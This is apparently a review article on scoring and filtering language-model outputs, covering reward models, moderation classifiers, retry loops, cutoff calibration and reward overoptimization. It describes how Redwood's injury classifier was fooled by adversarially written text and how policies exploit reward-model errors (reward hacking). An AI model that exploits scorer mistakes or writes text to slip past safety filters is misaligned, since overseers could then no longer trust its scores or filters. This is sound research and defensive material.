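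The classifier rejected about 25% of random drafts but 50–60% of the drafts that the loop generated. Acceptance rates that vary between prompts would produce this gap. If nine prompts in ten had an acceptance rate of 0.82 and the tenth had 0.11, the filter would reject 25% of first drafts, but the loop would retry the tenth prompt so often that half of all drafts would fail. This variation also means that the figure of one in 37,000 may be too favourable for the released text, because a scene that is leading up to a fight gets many more drafts than a quiet one, and the classifier has more chances to miss a bad sentence.

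The project mainly aimed to make the classifier robust by training it on examples that people had written to fool it. This roughly doubled the time contractors needed to find new examples that fooled it, from 13 to 26 minutes with a rewriting tool and from 20 to 44 without it. On ordinary text, the low failure rate came from the strict cutoff rather than this training, since a classifier without the training also missed 2 of the 2,447 injuries.

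A few months later, Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* said that the tone of its first announcement had been too positive. The goal had been a system that never produced an injury as far as anyone could tell, but the classifier still failed on randomly sampled text. One researcher took about 40 minutes to write a sentence in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly, and the classifier gave it an injury probability of 0.10%, low enough to pass. A strict cutoff can make failures rare on typical text and still miss obvious injuries in text written to get past it.

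### Reward models and moderation classifiers

Redwood's scorer detected one kind of violation and did not rate the overall quality of a sentence, so it was not a reward model in the usual sense. Content-moderation classifiers work the same way. *ADAGUARD* (Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent classifier from the bank Capital One that reads a user's message and a list of policies, then labels the message as compliant or in violation for each policy. Older classifiers such as Llama Guard use a fixed set of categories instead.

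Moderation scorers and reward models catch different faults, so neither can replace the other. The vague answer about the sky would pass any sensible moderation policy because it harms nobody, but a reward model would give it a low score. A reward model trained on general preferences may also give a high score to a fluent, helpful answer that contains somebody's home address.

The scorer's speed also matters more in a loop because the scorer may run many times per query. In tests by Kazemi Rad and colleagues, an 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard took 0.83 seconds per message, while their own model took 2.6 seconds without written reasoning and 11.6 seconds with it. Eight checks in a row would therefore add about 7, 21 or 93 seconds to the wait. The slower model was more accurate, but few users would wait a minute and a half for the checks to finish.

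Few published accounts describe using a preference-trained reward model to enforce a minimum score on live answers. Moderation appears to be far more common. *RAIL Guard* (Verma, Prasun and Kumar, 2026) describes labeling outputs safe or unsafe and blocking the unsafe ones as the dominant approach in deployed systems, though its evidence is citations of other guardrail designs rather than a count of deployments.

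The closest well-documented case comes from Nextdoor, a social network for neighbourhoods. In *Let AI Entertain You*, Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2023) used ChatGPT to write subject lines for emails that each featured one user's post. The existing method used the first words of the post. A reward model trained on data about which lines attracted more clicks compared the two subject lines, and the email was sent with the one it rated higher.

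Here, the old subject line's score served as the minimum. ChatGPT's line had to score higher than this fallback for the same post, so adding a constant to both scores would not have changed the outcome. This comparison avoids the problem that reward scores have no fixed zero point, provided that every prompt has an adequate fallback.

| Subject line | Change in user sessions |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT, written from scratch | −6.5% |
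| ChatGPT, extracted from the post | −2.8% |
| ChatGPT, extracted, but only if it beat the old line | +1.0% |

The reward model turned a loss into a gain even though it picked the more popular line only 67% of the time. It chose ChatGPT's line cautiously, identifying just 37% of the cases in which users preferred it, and the system otherwise fell back on a method that already worked. Scoring three or five ChatGPT lines instead of one brought no clear further benefit in live tests.

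### Feedback on what failed

A plain retry doesn't tell the model why its answer was rejected. Verma and colleagues tested whether including the reason helps. They collected 4,276 answers from four language models and scored them from 0 to 10 on eight qualities such as safety, privacy and transparency. Of these answers, 426 had an overall score below the minimum of 7, and each got up to three more attempts under three different methods. A language model separately rated usefulness from 1 to 5, and the original failing answers averaged 4.70.

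| Method | Reached the minimum, all eight qualities | Reached it, five fixable qualities | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry without feedback | 49.1% | 79.8% | 4.74 |
| Same model, with feedback | 60.3% | 86.6% | 4.78 |
| Separate safety model, with feedback | 96.9% | 96.9% | 3.65 |

The second column leaves out transparency, accountability and inclusivity. Between 82% and 93% of all answers failed on these standards, regardless of the model, so a retry is unlikely to pass them.

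The headline comparison, 96.9% against 49.1%, reflects both added feedback and a change of model. Feedback to the original model added 11 points. The other 37 came with a different model, which was told to satisfy all eight qualities and whose rewrites were much less useful. Of the 169 answers that the original model failed to repair, 21 ended up worse than they began, so the loop should keep the best version rather than the latest.

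Difficulty varied widely by subject here as well. Plain retries rescued 96% of the failed customer-support answers but only 33% of the failed code.

The same evaluator wrote the feedback and graded the rewrites, which is the experiment's weak point. A rewrite can therefore score higher by suiting the evaluator without being better, and no human checked whether this happened. Verma and colleagues acknowledge this dependence. The evaluator's fast and slow modes also agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.46. The evidence for feedback is promising, but it mostly shows that a model can raise a known score when told how.

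### Stopping at the first good candidate

eBay uses scored candidates to write summaries for payment disputes, in which a seller contests a customer's demand for a refund. The score that Agaram Sundar and Morabia describe is a weighted average of separate checks:

C(y) = (w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … ).

Each g is a score from 0 to 1 for how well the summary passes one check, such as for personal data, banned terms or the required format. The w's are the weights. The system draws candidates in parallel, keeps the best, and stops as soon as one reaches the minimum or time runs out. If none reaches the minimum, the case can go to human review.

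When the minimum applies to an average score, an answer can pass despite failing a serious check. With ten equally weighted checks and a minimum of 90%, a summary that leaks an account number but is otherwise perfect would pass. Separate minimums for the serious checks, like LaMDA's for safety, would prevent this.

A typical run makes five attempts, finishes within 20 seconds and reaches 91% compliance. Agaram Sundar and Morabia don't report how often the system falls back or what compliance a single attempt would reach, so the benefit of scoring several candidates is unknown.

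They report that sellers won 45.7% of 659 disputes with AI summaries and 34.6% of 1,548 without them, but warn that the cases were not randomly assigned. In their breakdown, about three quarters of the disputes with summaries concerned fraud, compared with under half of the others, and sellers win fraud cases more often anyway. If the disputes without summaries had the same mix of cases, sellers would have won about 43% of them, and the gap would shrink from 11 points to about 3.

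### Rejecting single steps

A long answer can fail because of one bad step, and discarding all of it wastes the good steps. Suppose a solution has ten steps and each is sound 90% of the time. Only 35% of solutions are then entirely sound, so generating whole solutions until one is sound takes 2.9 attempts on average. Checking each step and regenerating only the bad ones takes about as much text as 1.1 solutions, if the checker makes no mistakes.

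Xiong, Liu and colleagues built such a loop for mathematics in *Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?* (October 2026). The model writes a solution in steps of up to 2,048 tokens. After each step, a small set of added weights turns the same model into a scorer, which either accepts the step or has the model retry from the same point. The loop allows eight attempts per step and twelve rejections per solution. If all eight attempts fail, it keeps the one with the highest score. Once the twelve rejections are used up, it accepts everything after that.

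To train the scorer, Xiong and colleagues had to define a bad step. They had the model finish the solution many times from different points and recorded how often it reached the right answer. They counted a step as bad if it was the first to push this success rate clearly below a set fraction of its starting value. They left later steps unlabelled, because even a good step has a low success rate if it follows a bad one. When they labelled those steps as bad too, one model's average accuracy fell from 64.6% to 57.1%, and the loop used more text. A scorer for this job has to compare possible next steps from the same point, much as a preference-trained reward model compares answers to the same prompt.

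The table gives average accuracy in percent on five sets of competition problems.

| Method | Qwen3, 14 billion | R1-Distill-Llama, 8 billion | gpt-oss, 20 billion | Text generated, relative to one solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One solution | 54.5 | 25.1 | 56.7 | 1 |
| Steps rejected at random | 54.5 | 20.9 | 60.3 | 1.1–1.3 |
| Steps rejected by a separate verifier (LATTS) | 56.2 | 24.8 | 56.3 | 1.1 |
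| Steps rejected by the trained scorer | 64.6 | 30.5 | 66.8 | 1.2–1.4 |
| Best of eight solutions, by a reward model | 61.3 | 32.5 | 67.7 | 7.3–8.1 |

Random rejection is a control, like random selection in fine-tuning experiments. It shows that redrawing steps does little by itself and that most of the gain came from knowing which steps to redraw. The loop came close to or beat best-of-8 while generating about a sixth as much text. The last column leaves out the work of scoring each step, so the real reduction in computation is somewhat smaller. Training the scorer also requires problems with known answers, which requests for essays or advice don't have.

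### Dropping weak drafts midway

Speculative rejection saves computation in best-of-n by dropping drafts that look poor before they are finished. In *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection*, Sun, Haider and colleagues (2024) start far more drafts than a processor has the memory to finish, perhaps 5,000. They all fit at first because short drafts take up little memory. When the memory is nearly full, the reward model scores the unfinished drafts and the system drops the worst half. This repeats until the remaining drafts are complete, and the system returns the one with the highest score.

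Because the cutoff is a rank within the batch, it adjusts to each prompt and always leaves at least one draft to return. But like ordinary best-of-n, it doesn't detect when every draft is bad.

The method relies on early scores predicting final ones. When a prompt asked for help robbing a bank account, a draft that opened with a warning scored 2.92 partway through and 8.19 at the end, while one that began to explain how hackers work scored −1.88 and then −0.50. The prediction is far from perfect because reward models are normally trained on complete answers, and the method may discard an answer that starts slowly before it gets to the point.

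In one test, ordinary best-of-n needed between 16 and 32 processors to match the score that speculative rejection reached on one. Sun and colleagues also had GPT-4 Turbo compare each method's answers with those from best-of-120. Averaged over three models, speculative rejection won 66% of the comparisons and best-of-3,840 won 63%, though best-of-3,840 did better on one of the models, by 76% to 69%. Speculative rejection's win rate was lowest, at 56%, on the one model already trained to follow instructions, which is the kind most users would talk to. That model's answers were shorter, which left fewer chances to drop a draft.

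## Where should the minimum score be set?

Suppose a filter has a minimum score of 1.0. When the prompt asks for a limerick, a bad answer scores 1.5 and a good one 3.0. When it asks about a drug dose, a bad answer scores −1.5 and a good one 0.5. The filter releases the bad limerick and withholds the good answer about the dose. No single cutoff works for both prompts, because it would have to be above 1.5 to block the bad limerick and at most 0.5 to release the good answer about the dose. This happens even though the reward model ranks both pairs correctly, which is all that preference training requires.

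Real reward models show large differences of this kind. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) measured how much of the variation in scores lies between prompts rather than between answers to the same prompt. On HelpSteer2, a dataset of answers with human ratings, the share was 34% to 64% for six reward models and about zero for the human ratings. In the same paper, cutoffs set to keep 30% of the answers in part of an older dataset, HelpSteer, kept 46% to 60% of the answers in HelpSteer2 for five of the six models.

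Subtracting each prompt's average score made selection worse on HelpSteer. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski estimated the averages from 12 extra answers per prompt, subtracted them, and kept the top 30% of answers overall. The average helpfulness of the kept answers fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Some prompts had better answers than others, and the subtraction removed this information along with the arbitrary part of the score.

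Small reward models trained to match each prompt's average rating chose answers that were rated about 0.1 points higher than those chosen by models trained without that target. The models trained without it were slightly better at ranking answers to the same prompt, so accuracy on preference pairs doesn't show whether a model suits a fixed cutoff.

### Precision, recall and false positive rate

Recall is the share of good drafts that a filter passes. The false positive rate is the share of bad drafts that it passes. Precision is the share of passed drafts that are good, and it also depends on how many good drafts the policy writes. If g is the share of good drafts, t the recall and f the false positive rate, then

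acceptance rate = g · t + (1 − g) · f,

precision = g · t / ( g · t + (1 − g) · f ).

If a filter passes 90% of good drafts and 10% of bad ones, its precision is 97% on an easy prompt where 80% of drafts are good. On a hard prompt where 5% are good, the good drafts that pass make up 4.5% of all drafts and the bad ones that pass make up 9.5%, so precision is only 32%. To reach 95% precision on the hard prompt while still passing 90% of good drafts, the filter could pass only 0.25% of bad ones.

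Rates averaged over many prompts can make a useless filter look good. Suppose 90% of drafts are good on half of the prompts and 10% are good on the other half, and a filter passes every draft on the first half and none on the second. Its recall is 90% and its false positive rate is 10%, the same as before, but retrying can't help because every draft for a given prompt gets the same result. Xiong and colleagues warn that a scorer of reasoning steps can look accurate in this way if it has learned only which problems are hard.

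### How retries add false acceptances

The regeneration loop stops at the first draft that passes. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for its success on a prompt if the drafts are independent:

chance of releasing a good answer within N tries = precision × ( 1 − (1 − acceptance rate)^N ).

Replacing precision with 1 − precision gives the chance of releasing a bad answer. On the hard prompt, the acceptance rate is 14%, and the results are:

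| Tries allowed | Good answer released | Bad answer released | Nothing released |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5% | 9.5% | 86.0% |
| 8 | 22.5% | 47.6% | 29.9% |
| 32 | 31.9% | 67.3% | 0.8% |
| No limit | 32.1% | 67.9% | 0% |

The user gets a bad answer 9.5% of the time with one try and about 48% of the time with up to eight. In every row, about two thirds of the released answers are bad, so the filter's precision on this prompt doesn't change. Bad answers become more frequent because the extra tries mostly turn refusals into released answers.

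Precision also falls over a mix of prompts. If half of the prompts are like the easy one and half like the hard one, 13% of the answers released after a single try are bad. With up to eight tries, 30% are bad, because about two thirds of the extra answers come from hard prompts, compared with 16% of those released after a single try. An operator who measures precision on first drafts will therefore overestimate the precision of the loop.

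*Verification-Gated Redraw and Repair for Local Small Language Models* (2026) recorded such false acceptances for two small models on 72 tasks. A set of public checks determined when to stop, and stricter tests ran only after all attempts had ended. Of the accepted answers, 25 of 69 from one model and 11 of 62 from the other failed the stricter tests. All 95 rejected answers failed them too, so the checks' only errors in this sample were false acceptances. The first model's accepted answers were wrong more often on later attempts (8 of 15) than on the first (17 of 54), but the numbers are small and the second model showed no such rise.

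The best number of tries depends on how harmful a bad answer is. If a good answer is worth 1, a refusal 0 and a bad answer −c, each try on the hard prompt adds 0.045 − 0.095c on average. Once c exceeds 0.47, it is better not to try at all. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) tested this on programming problems, using ordinary unit tests as the filter and a much larger set of tests to judge correctness. Even when computation was treated as free, the best limit was often below 10 tries. For some weak models, it was zero when the penalty for a wrong program exceeded the value of a correct one.

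The best cutoff also depends on the number of attempts. Iyengar studied software agents whose patches were scored by a language model for the probability of being correct. With one attempt per issue, a minimum score of 0.5 lowered the share of issues solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the filter rejected some correct patches and there was no second attempt. A planner fitted to a small labelled sample used no cutoff for one attempt, a lenient one for two, and a stricter one from four. The share of issues solved treats a refusal and a wrong patch as equally bad. If wrong patches are worse than refusals, a cutoff could make sense even for a single attempt.

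Asking several judges about each draft raises precision only if the majority vote increases the acceptance of good drafts by a larger factor than the acceptance of bad ones. In Iyengar's data on competition mathematics, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges, and using nine votes instead of one changed the success rate by at most 0.3 points. On graduate-level science questions, the judges' mistakes overlapped less, and nine votes raised the success rate by as much as 4.8 points.

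### Letting annotators reject every answer

Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, give the reward model a meaningful zero by changing the question put to annotators. Besides choosing the best answer, annotators can reject all of them. For answers with scores R₁, R₂ and so on, the choice model is

P(choose answer i) = exp(Rᵢ) / ( 1 + exp(R₁) + exp(R₂) + … ),

P(reject all) = 1 / ( 1 + exp(R₁) + exp(R₂) + … ).

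The 1 is e⁰, because rejection has a fixed score of 0. Training raises the probability of whatever the annotators chose, including rejection. If two answers score 1.0 and −0.5, the model predicts that annotators choose the first 63% of the time, the second 14% and reject both 23%. Adding 10 to both scores would leave the odds between the two answers unchanged, but the predicted chance of rejection would fall almost to zero. The rejections in the data therefore determine the additive constant, which ordinary preference pairs leave arbitrary.

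When annotators see only one answer, they accept it with probability σ(R), where R is its score. At a score of zero they are equally likely to accept or reject it, so zero is the natural pass mark. The score measures quality relative to a standard that can vary by prompt. For example, annotators may reject a drug-dose answer for vagueness they would accept in a limerick. Zero is a low bar for sensitive uses, because annotators would reject half of the answers at that score. An operator who wants each passing answer to have at least a 95% chance of acceptance needs a minimum of log 19, or about 2.9.

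A pass mark of zero suits a single draft, but best-of-n tends to pick the draft that the reward model overrates most. Suppose all the answers to a hard prompt are bad and 4% of them score above zero by mistake. The best of 32 then scores above zero 73% of the time. Rho and Lee raise the cutoff to compensate. They collect scores on hard prompts, let F(r) be the share of scores at or below r, and choose the cutoff τ for N samples so that

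F(τ)^N = F(0).

In the example, τ would be the score that only 0.13% of answers exceed, and the best of 32 would again pass 4% of the time. In the experiment, the cutoff rose from 0.26 for 4 samples to 0.60 for 16 and 0.75 for 32. This calibration uses no human labels, because the reward model's scores determine which prompts count as hard. It corrects for picking the maximum of many noisy scores, but it can't detect a kind of bad answer that the reward model always overrates.

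The resulting procedure, best of mini-N in-loop, draws answers in batches. In the main test, it drew 16 answers and released the best one if it scored above 0.60. If not, it drew 16 more and released the best of all 32 if that answer scored above 0.75. Otherwise it returned no answer.

The policy had to continue film reviews in a positive tone, and a sentiment classifier's score served as the true quality. With ordinary best-of-n and a pass mark of zero, false acceptances rose from 104 at n = 1 to 210 at n = 32, although average true quality also rose. The calibrated filter cut them to 63, while mean reward fell only from 0.486 to 0.466. Rho and Lee say the test set had 1,000 prompts, but their detailed counts add up to 2,000, so the rate per prompt is uncertain.

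| | Best-of-32, minimum of 0 | Calibrated filter |
|---|---|---|
| Good answers released | 1,539 | 1,053 |
| Bad answers released | 210 | 63 |
| Good answers withheld | 74 | 548 |
| Bad answers withheld | 177 | 336 |

The whole gain came from withholding more answers, 884 instead of 251. The new procedure did not find better answers, since the best candidate was truly bad in 399 cases, compared with 387 before. Users received 147 fewer bad answers and 486 fewer good ones, which is worthwhile only if a bad answer does more than three times as much harm as a missing good one. The small fall in mean reward probably doesn't reflect the loss of good answers, because the mean seems to include withheld candidates. Rho and Lee don't test a higher fixed cutoff on ordinary best-of-32, which might have done as well.

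The experiment was small and favourable to the method. The policy had 270 million parameters, and the task was a single, easily scored quality. Rho and Lee simulated the labellers' choices by adding random noise to the classifier's scores, in exactly the form that the choice model assumes. Rejection also had a true score of zero on every prompt, so the experiment didn't test whether the reward model can learn a standard that varies between prompts, which is the method's main attraction.

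### Calibrating on labelled answers

An operator can also keep the existing reward model and choose the cutoff from a calibration set, a separate collection of prompts with labelled answers:

1. Collect prompts like those that the filter will serve.
2. Generate and score answers with the same policy and reward model as in deployment.
3. Have people label each answer good or bad.
4. For each possible cutoff, count the released answers and the bad ones among them.
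5. Choose the lowest cutoff whose error rate is safely below the limit.

A cutoff can look safe by luck when the sample is small. To be 95% confident that at most 5% of released answers are bad, an operator must check 59 released answers and find none bad, or check 93 and find only one. For a limit of 1%, the operator must check 299 and find none. Trying many cutoffs makes it more likely that one looks safe by chance. *Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch and colleagues, 2023) uses a method called Learn Then Test, which treats each cutoff as a separate statistical test and corrects for the number of tests. With 100 cutoffs, the simplest correction raises the first requirement from 59 answers to 149.

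Conformal methods offer guarantees that hold for any scorer, however inaccurate. One of them, conformal risk control, sets the cutoff in *Pause and Reflect* (2026), a paper on combining several chains of reasoning. For n calibration prompts and an error limit α, it chooses the most permissive cutoff for which

( bad answers released + 1 ) / ( n + 1 ) ≤ α.

With 999 calibration prompts and a limit of 5%, the filter may release up to 49 bad answers on the calibration set. If the next prompt comes from the same source, the chance that the filter releases a bad answer to it is then at most 5%, averaged over possible calibration sets and new prompts. This is because the new prompt is equally likely to be any one of the 1,000 prompts taken together. Adding 1 to the 49 in case its answer is also bad gives 50 out of 1,000, or 5%.

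This guarantee limits the share of all prompts that get a wrong answer, which differs from the error rate among released answers. A filter that answers 10% of prompts and gets half of those wrong meets the 5% limit, and a filter that never answers meets any limit. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) argues that the error rate among released answers is more useful in practice, since the operator can already see how often the system answers.

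That error rate is harder to control because it can rise or fall as the cutoff loosens. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) constructs a case in which an earlier method exceeds its error limit by picking the loosest cutoff that looks safe on the calibration data. The paper's method starts from a strict cutoff shown to be safe on separate data, and loosens it only as far as its safety margin allows. The margin is the share of prompts answered times the gap between the limit and the error rate. If the strict cutoff answers 40% of prompts with 5% errors and the limit is 10%, the margin is 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02. With 1,000 calibration prompts, the cutoff can then move past the scores of at most 20 more prompts.

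Retries cause a similar problem for conformal risk control, which assumes that raising the minimum score never creates a new error. Suppose the first draft is good and scores 1.2, and the second is bad and scores 1.6. The system releases the good draft if the minimum is 1.0, but if the minimum is 1.5, it rejects that draft, tries again and releases the bad one.

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, avoid this by limiting the harm of the worst draft that passes. They generate several drafts per calibration prompt, have people rate the harm in all of them, and assign each cutoff the worst rating among the drafts it would pass. A stricter cutoff can only remove drafts from that set, so it never raises the worst rating. The system can then release any passing draft, including the first, and declines if none passes. The method can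 limit the average harm in the worst 5% of cases, for example, as well as the overall average. The true risk stays below the limit with a chosen level of confidence, such as 95%, though the proof is exact only as the calibration set grows very large. The guarantee still holds if the scorer disagrees with the human raters, but the system has to decline more often.

Quach and colleagues calibrate a complete sampling loop, which draws answers, discards poor ones and near-copies, and stops when the remaining set is judged likely enough to contain an acceptable answer. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of calibration set, the loop produces a set with at least one acceptable answer for at least a fraction 1 − ε of new prompts. This could suit a radiologist choosing among draft reports, but some of the drafts may be wrong.

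### When new prompts differ

All these guarantees require new prompts to resemble the calibration set. The usual technical condition is exchangeability, which means that the calibration prompts and the new one are equally likely to appear in any order. *ConformalGuard* (2026), which applies conformal methods to email classification, states that if the probability of any event differs by at most ε between the calibration data and the new data, an error limit of α weakens to α + ε. With an ε of 0.1, a 5% limit could become 15%.

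*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) calibrated filters for factual claims on one distribution and tested them on another. With a three-billion-parameter Llama model as the scorer, the factuality guarantee frequently failed on all three datasets. Some scoring methods that had seemed robust with another model also got worse.

Even when the mix of prompts is right, the guarantee covers only an average over prompts. A cutoff can satisfy a 10% error limit even if the answers it accepts are very accurate on easy questions and often wrong on hard ones. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, found that a single cutoff exceeded its limit in up to 47% of trials after a moderate change in the mix of questions. They calibrate separate cutoffs for groups defined by topic and difficulty,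 with a general cutoff as a backup. On one set of science questions, this removed the observed violations for two of three models, but the share of questions answered fell by 22 to 37 percentage points. The method also needs enough labelled examples in every group, and the operator has to know which groups matter.

### Resetting the cutoff after a change

A new reward model needs a new cutoff even if it ranks answers exactly as the old one did, because retraining can shift or stretch the scores. A new policy also needs a new cutoff, even if the reward model stays the same. Iyengar compared the wrong answers that two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, gave to mathematics problems. At a fixed cutoff, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often for 16 of 19 reward models. After Iyengar reset the cutoffs so that 90% of each Llama model's correct answers passed, this was true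 for only 9 of 19, about what chance would produce.

A stronger policy can have a higher false positive rate and still have a smaller share of wrong answers among those accepted. On a set of programming problems, Iyengar found that 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, passed the unit tests, compared with 31% of those from GPT-4o. If the weak model were right 10% of the time and the strong one 85%, and every correct program passed, 12% of the weak model's accepted programs would be wrong, compared with 5% of the strong model's. Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of accepted programs that were wrong, which explains how they could find that weaker models produce more false positives.

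An operator can get a first estimate of a filter's benefit for a new policy without running the full retry loop. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) tested 144 pairings of a solver model with a checker model, allowing up to ten tries per problem. A single round of checking labelled solutions was a good predictor of the accuracy gain from retrying.

*ConformalGuard* advises freezing an updated scorer, collecting and scoring fresh labelled examples, and recomputing the cutoff before deployment. If only the reward model has changed, an operator could save some labelling by rescoring the old answers, provided that the new model didn't train on them. If the policy has changed, people have to label new answers, because the old ones no longer represent the answers the filter will receive.

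## When does a higher score stop meaning a better answer?

A reward model that judges ordinary answers well may still misjudge the answers it scores highest, which are the ones optimization selects. As developers push the score up, true quality usually rises at first, then levels off or falls. This is called overoptimization, or also reward hacking, especially when a policy earns high scores by exploiting the reward model's mistakes. It is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

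### Measuring the decline with a gold model

To detect overoptimization, researchers need a second measure of quality that the policy isn't optimizing. Human ratings would work, but plotting detailed curves would take too many of them. Gao and colleagues instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT project. They used its scores to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as the preferred one.

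Gao and colleagues trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs to serve as proxies for the gold model. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using best-of-n in some runs and PPO without a KL penalty in others. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score typically peaked and then fell.

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and shift the gold scores so that the starting policy averages zero. Two simple formulas fitted the gold scores:

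best-of-n: R(d) = d · (α − β · d),

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (α − β · log d).

Here α describes the early gains and β how quickly they erode. Both are fitted separately for each method, and this β has nothing to do with the coefficient of the KL penalty. The gold score peaks where the slope of the curve is zero:

best-of-n: α − 2βd = 0, so d = α/(2β),

reinforcement learning: α − β · log d − β = 0, so d = exp(α/β − 1).

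Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25 for best-of-n. The gold score would then peak at 1.0 when d = 2, which is a KL of 4 nats or about 147 draws. At 60,000 draws it would fall to 0.66. For reinforcement learning with α = 1 and β = 0.4, the gold score would peak at d = 4.5, a KL of about 20 nats.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to the starting policy, where its slope is infinite.

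Larger proxy reward models and more training data reduced the decline in gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Policy size mattered less. The 6-billion-parameter policy started out better than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, so it gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Reinforcement learning used more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve and to overoptimize, but the two methods look more alike when we plot the gold score against the proxy score instead of against KL divergence. In that plot, reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between the two scores than best-of-n but reached a higher peak gold score.

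The gold model is itself a reward model, so the experiment measures how far a small scorer departs from a large one of the same family. It doesn't measure any difference between the labels and what people want. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found similar declines even with DPO and related methods, which don't use a separate reward model. The declines often appeared before training had completed one pass through the data.

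### Why selection finds the scorer's mistakes

We can think of a score as true quality plus an error. Choosing the highest score favours good answers, but it also favours answers that the reward model overrates. If quality and error are independent and both follow a normal distribution, then

expected quality above average = (score above average) · Var(quality) / ( Var(quality) + Var(error) ).

If the two variances are equal, an answer that scores 3 points above the mean is only 1.5 points better on average. The score exaggerates the improvement, but a higher score still means a better answer. So this effect alone can't explain why the gold score falls.

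Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep giving longer answers higher scores even when the extra length no longer helps.

Gui and colleagues describe the consequences for best-of-n with an integral. Rank all the answers that the policy might write to a prompt by score, from u = 0 for the lowest to u = 1 for the highest. Let Q(u) be the average true quality of answers at rank u. The average true quality of the best of N draws is then

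V(N) = ∫ Q(u) · N · uᴺ⁻¹ du, with u running from 0 to 1.

The factor N · uᴺ⁻¹ is the density of the winning answer's rank. As N grows, this density concentrates near u = 1, so V depends increasingly on the highest-scoring answers. V can fall as N grows only if Q falls somewhere, meaning that answers at some higher rank are worse on average than those at a lower one.

If the reward model goes wrong only on its highest-scoring 0.1% of answers, the flaw can change the average quality of best-of-8 answers by at most 0.8% of the full quality range. For best-of-1,000, the limit is 63%.

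### Three kinds of error

A very high score can come from a good answer with a moderate scoring error or from a bad answer with a larger one. Which is more likely depends on how quickly scoring errors become rarer as they get larger.

Suppose half the answers are bad (quality 0) and half are good (quality 1). The table shows the chance that an answer with a given score is good when the error follows a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation 1, a Laplace distribution with scale 1, or a heavy-tailed Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom.

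| Score | Gaussian | Laplace | Heavy-tailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 92% | 73% | 75% |
| 6 | 99.6% | 73% | 66% |
| 20 | Almost 100% | 73% | 55% |

With Gaussian errors, an error of 6 is about 245 times rarer than an error of 5, so an answer that scores 6 is almost certainly good. With Laplace errors, each additional point makes an error 2.7 times rarer, so a score of 20 is no better evidence of quality than a score of 3. With heavy-tailed errors, an error of 20 is almost as common as an error of 19, so an extreme score is very weak evidence of quality.

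As n grows, the quality of best-of-n answers keeps improving if the reward model's errors are Gaussian, plateaus if they are Laplace, and eventually returns to that of a randomly chosen answer if they are heavy-tailed. Gui and colleagues prove this when quality is bounded and the errors are independent of it.

The result for Gaussian errors can reverse if bad answers have larger errors than good ones. The highest scores then go mostly to bad answers with very large errors, and best-of-n can do worse than picking at random. In one such simulation, quality fell at large n even though the reward model ranked about 83% of pairs correctly.

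The decline may also begin at a larger N than developers test, so quality can still be rising at the largest N they try. Gui and colleagues simulated a distribution with only slightly heavy tails, for which the theory predicts an eventual decline, and saw none in 512 draws.

### How often selection fails in practice

Gui and colleagues checked how common such failures are in public collections of answers whose correctness was known. Their analysis covered 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 answers per prompt. The highest-scoring eighth of the answers was worse than average in only 6 of the 65 model-task combinations, all of them in code generation.

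One of the six reward models did best with two draws and lost 5.9 percentage points of accuracy by 32. Three others already did worse than random selection with two draws, and by 32 they had lost between 7.6 and 17.1 points. One of these three was Nemotron, which has 340 billion parameters, so a large reward model can also fail this way.

Failures may be more common with more draws or weaker reward models. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to draw up to 512 answers to each school mathematics problem from GSM8K. With all three reward models they tested, the selected answers eventually got worse as the number of draws grew. But Gui and colleagues saw no clear decline on the same kind of problem with a different policy, four other reward models and up to 256 draws. The safe number of draws therefore depends on the policy and the reward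 model as well as the task.

### How far each use can move

Best-of-n can multiply an answer's probability by at most n, and a threshold filter by at most one divided by the acceptance rate, but reinforcement learning has no such limit.

Suppose the reference model writes a certain bad answer once in a billion attempts, and the reward model mistakenly scores it 3 points above all other answers, which score about the same. Best-of-64 would return it at most 64 times in a billion. A filter with a 5% acceptance rate would release it about 20 times in a billion. But the RL optimum with a KL coefficient of 0.1 multiplies the answer's odds by e³⁰, or about 10 trillion, so the policy would write it almost every time.

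Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, give the general rule. If the reward model overrates an answer by some amount, the RL optimum gives it extra weight equal to

exp( amount overrated / KL coefficient ).

The harm from errors can therefore grow very quickly as developers weaken the penalty.

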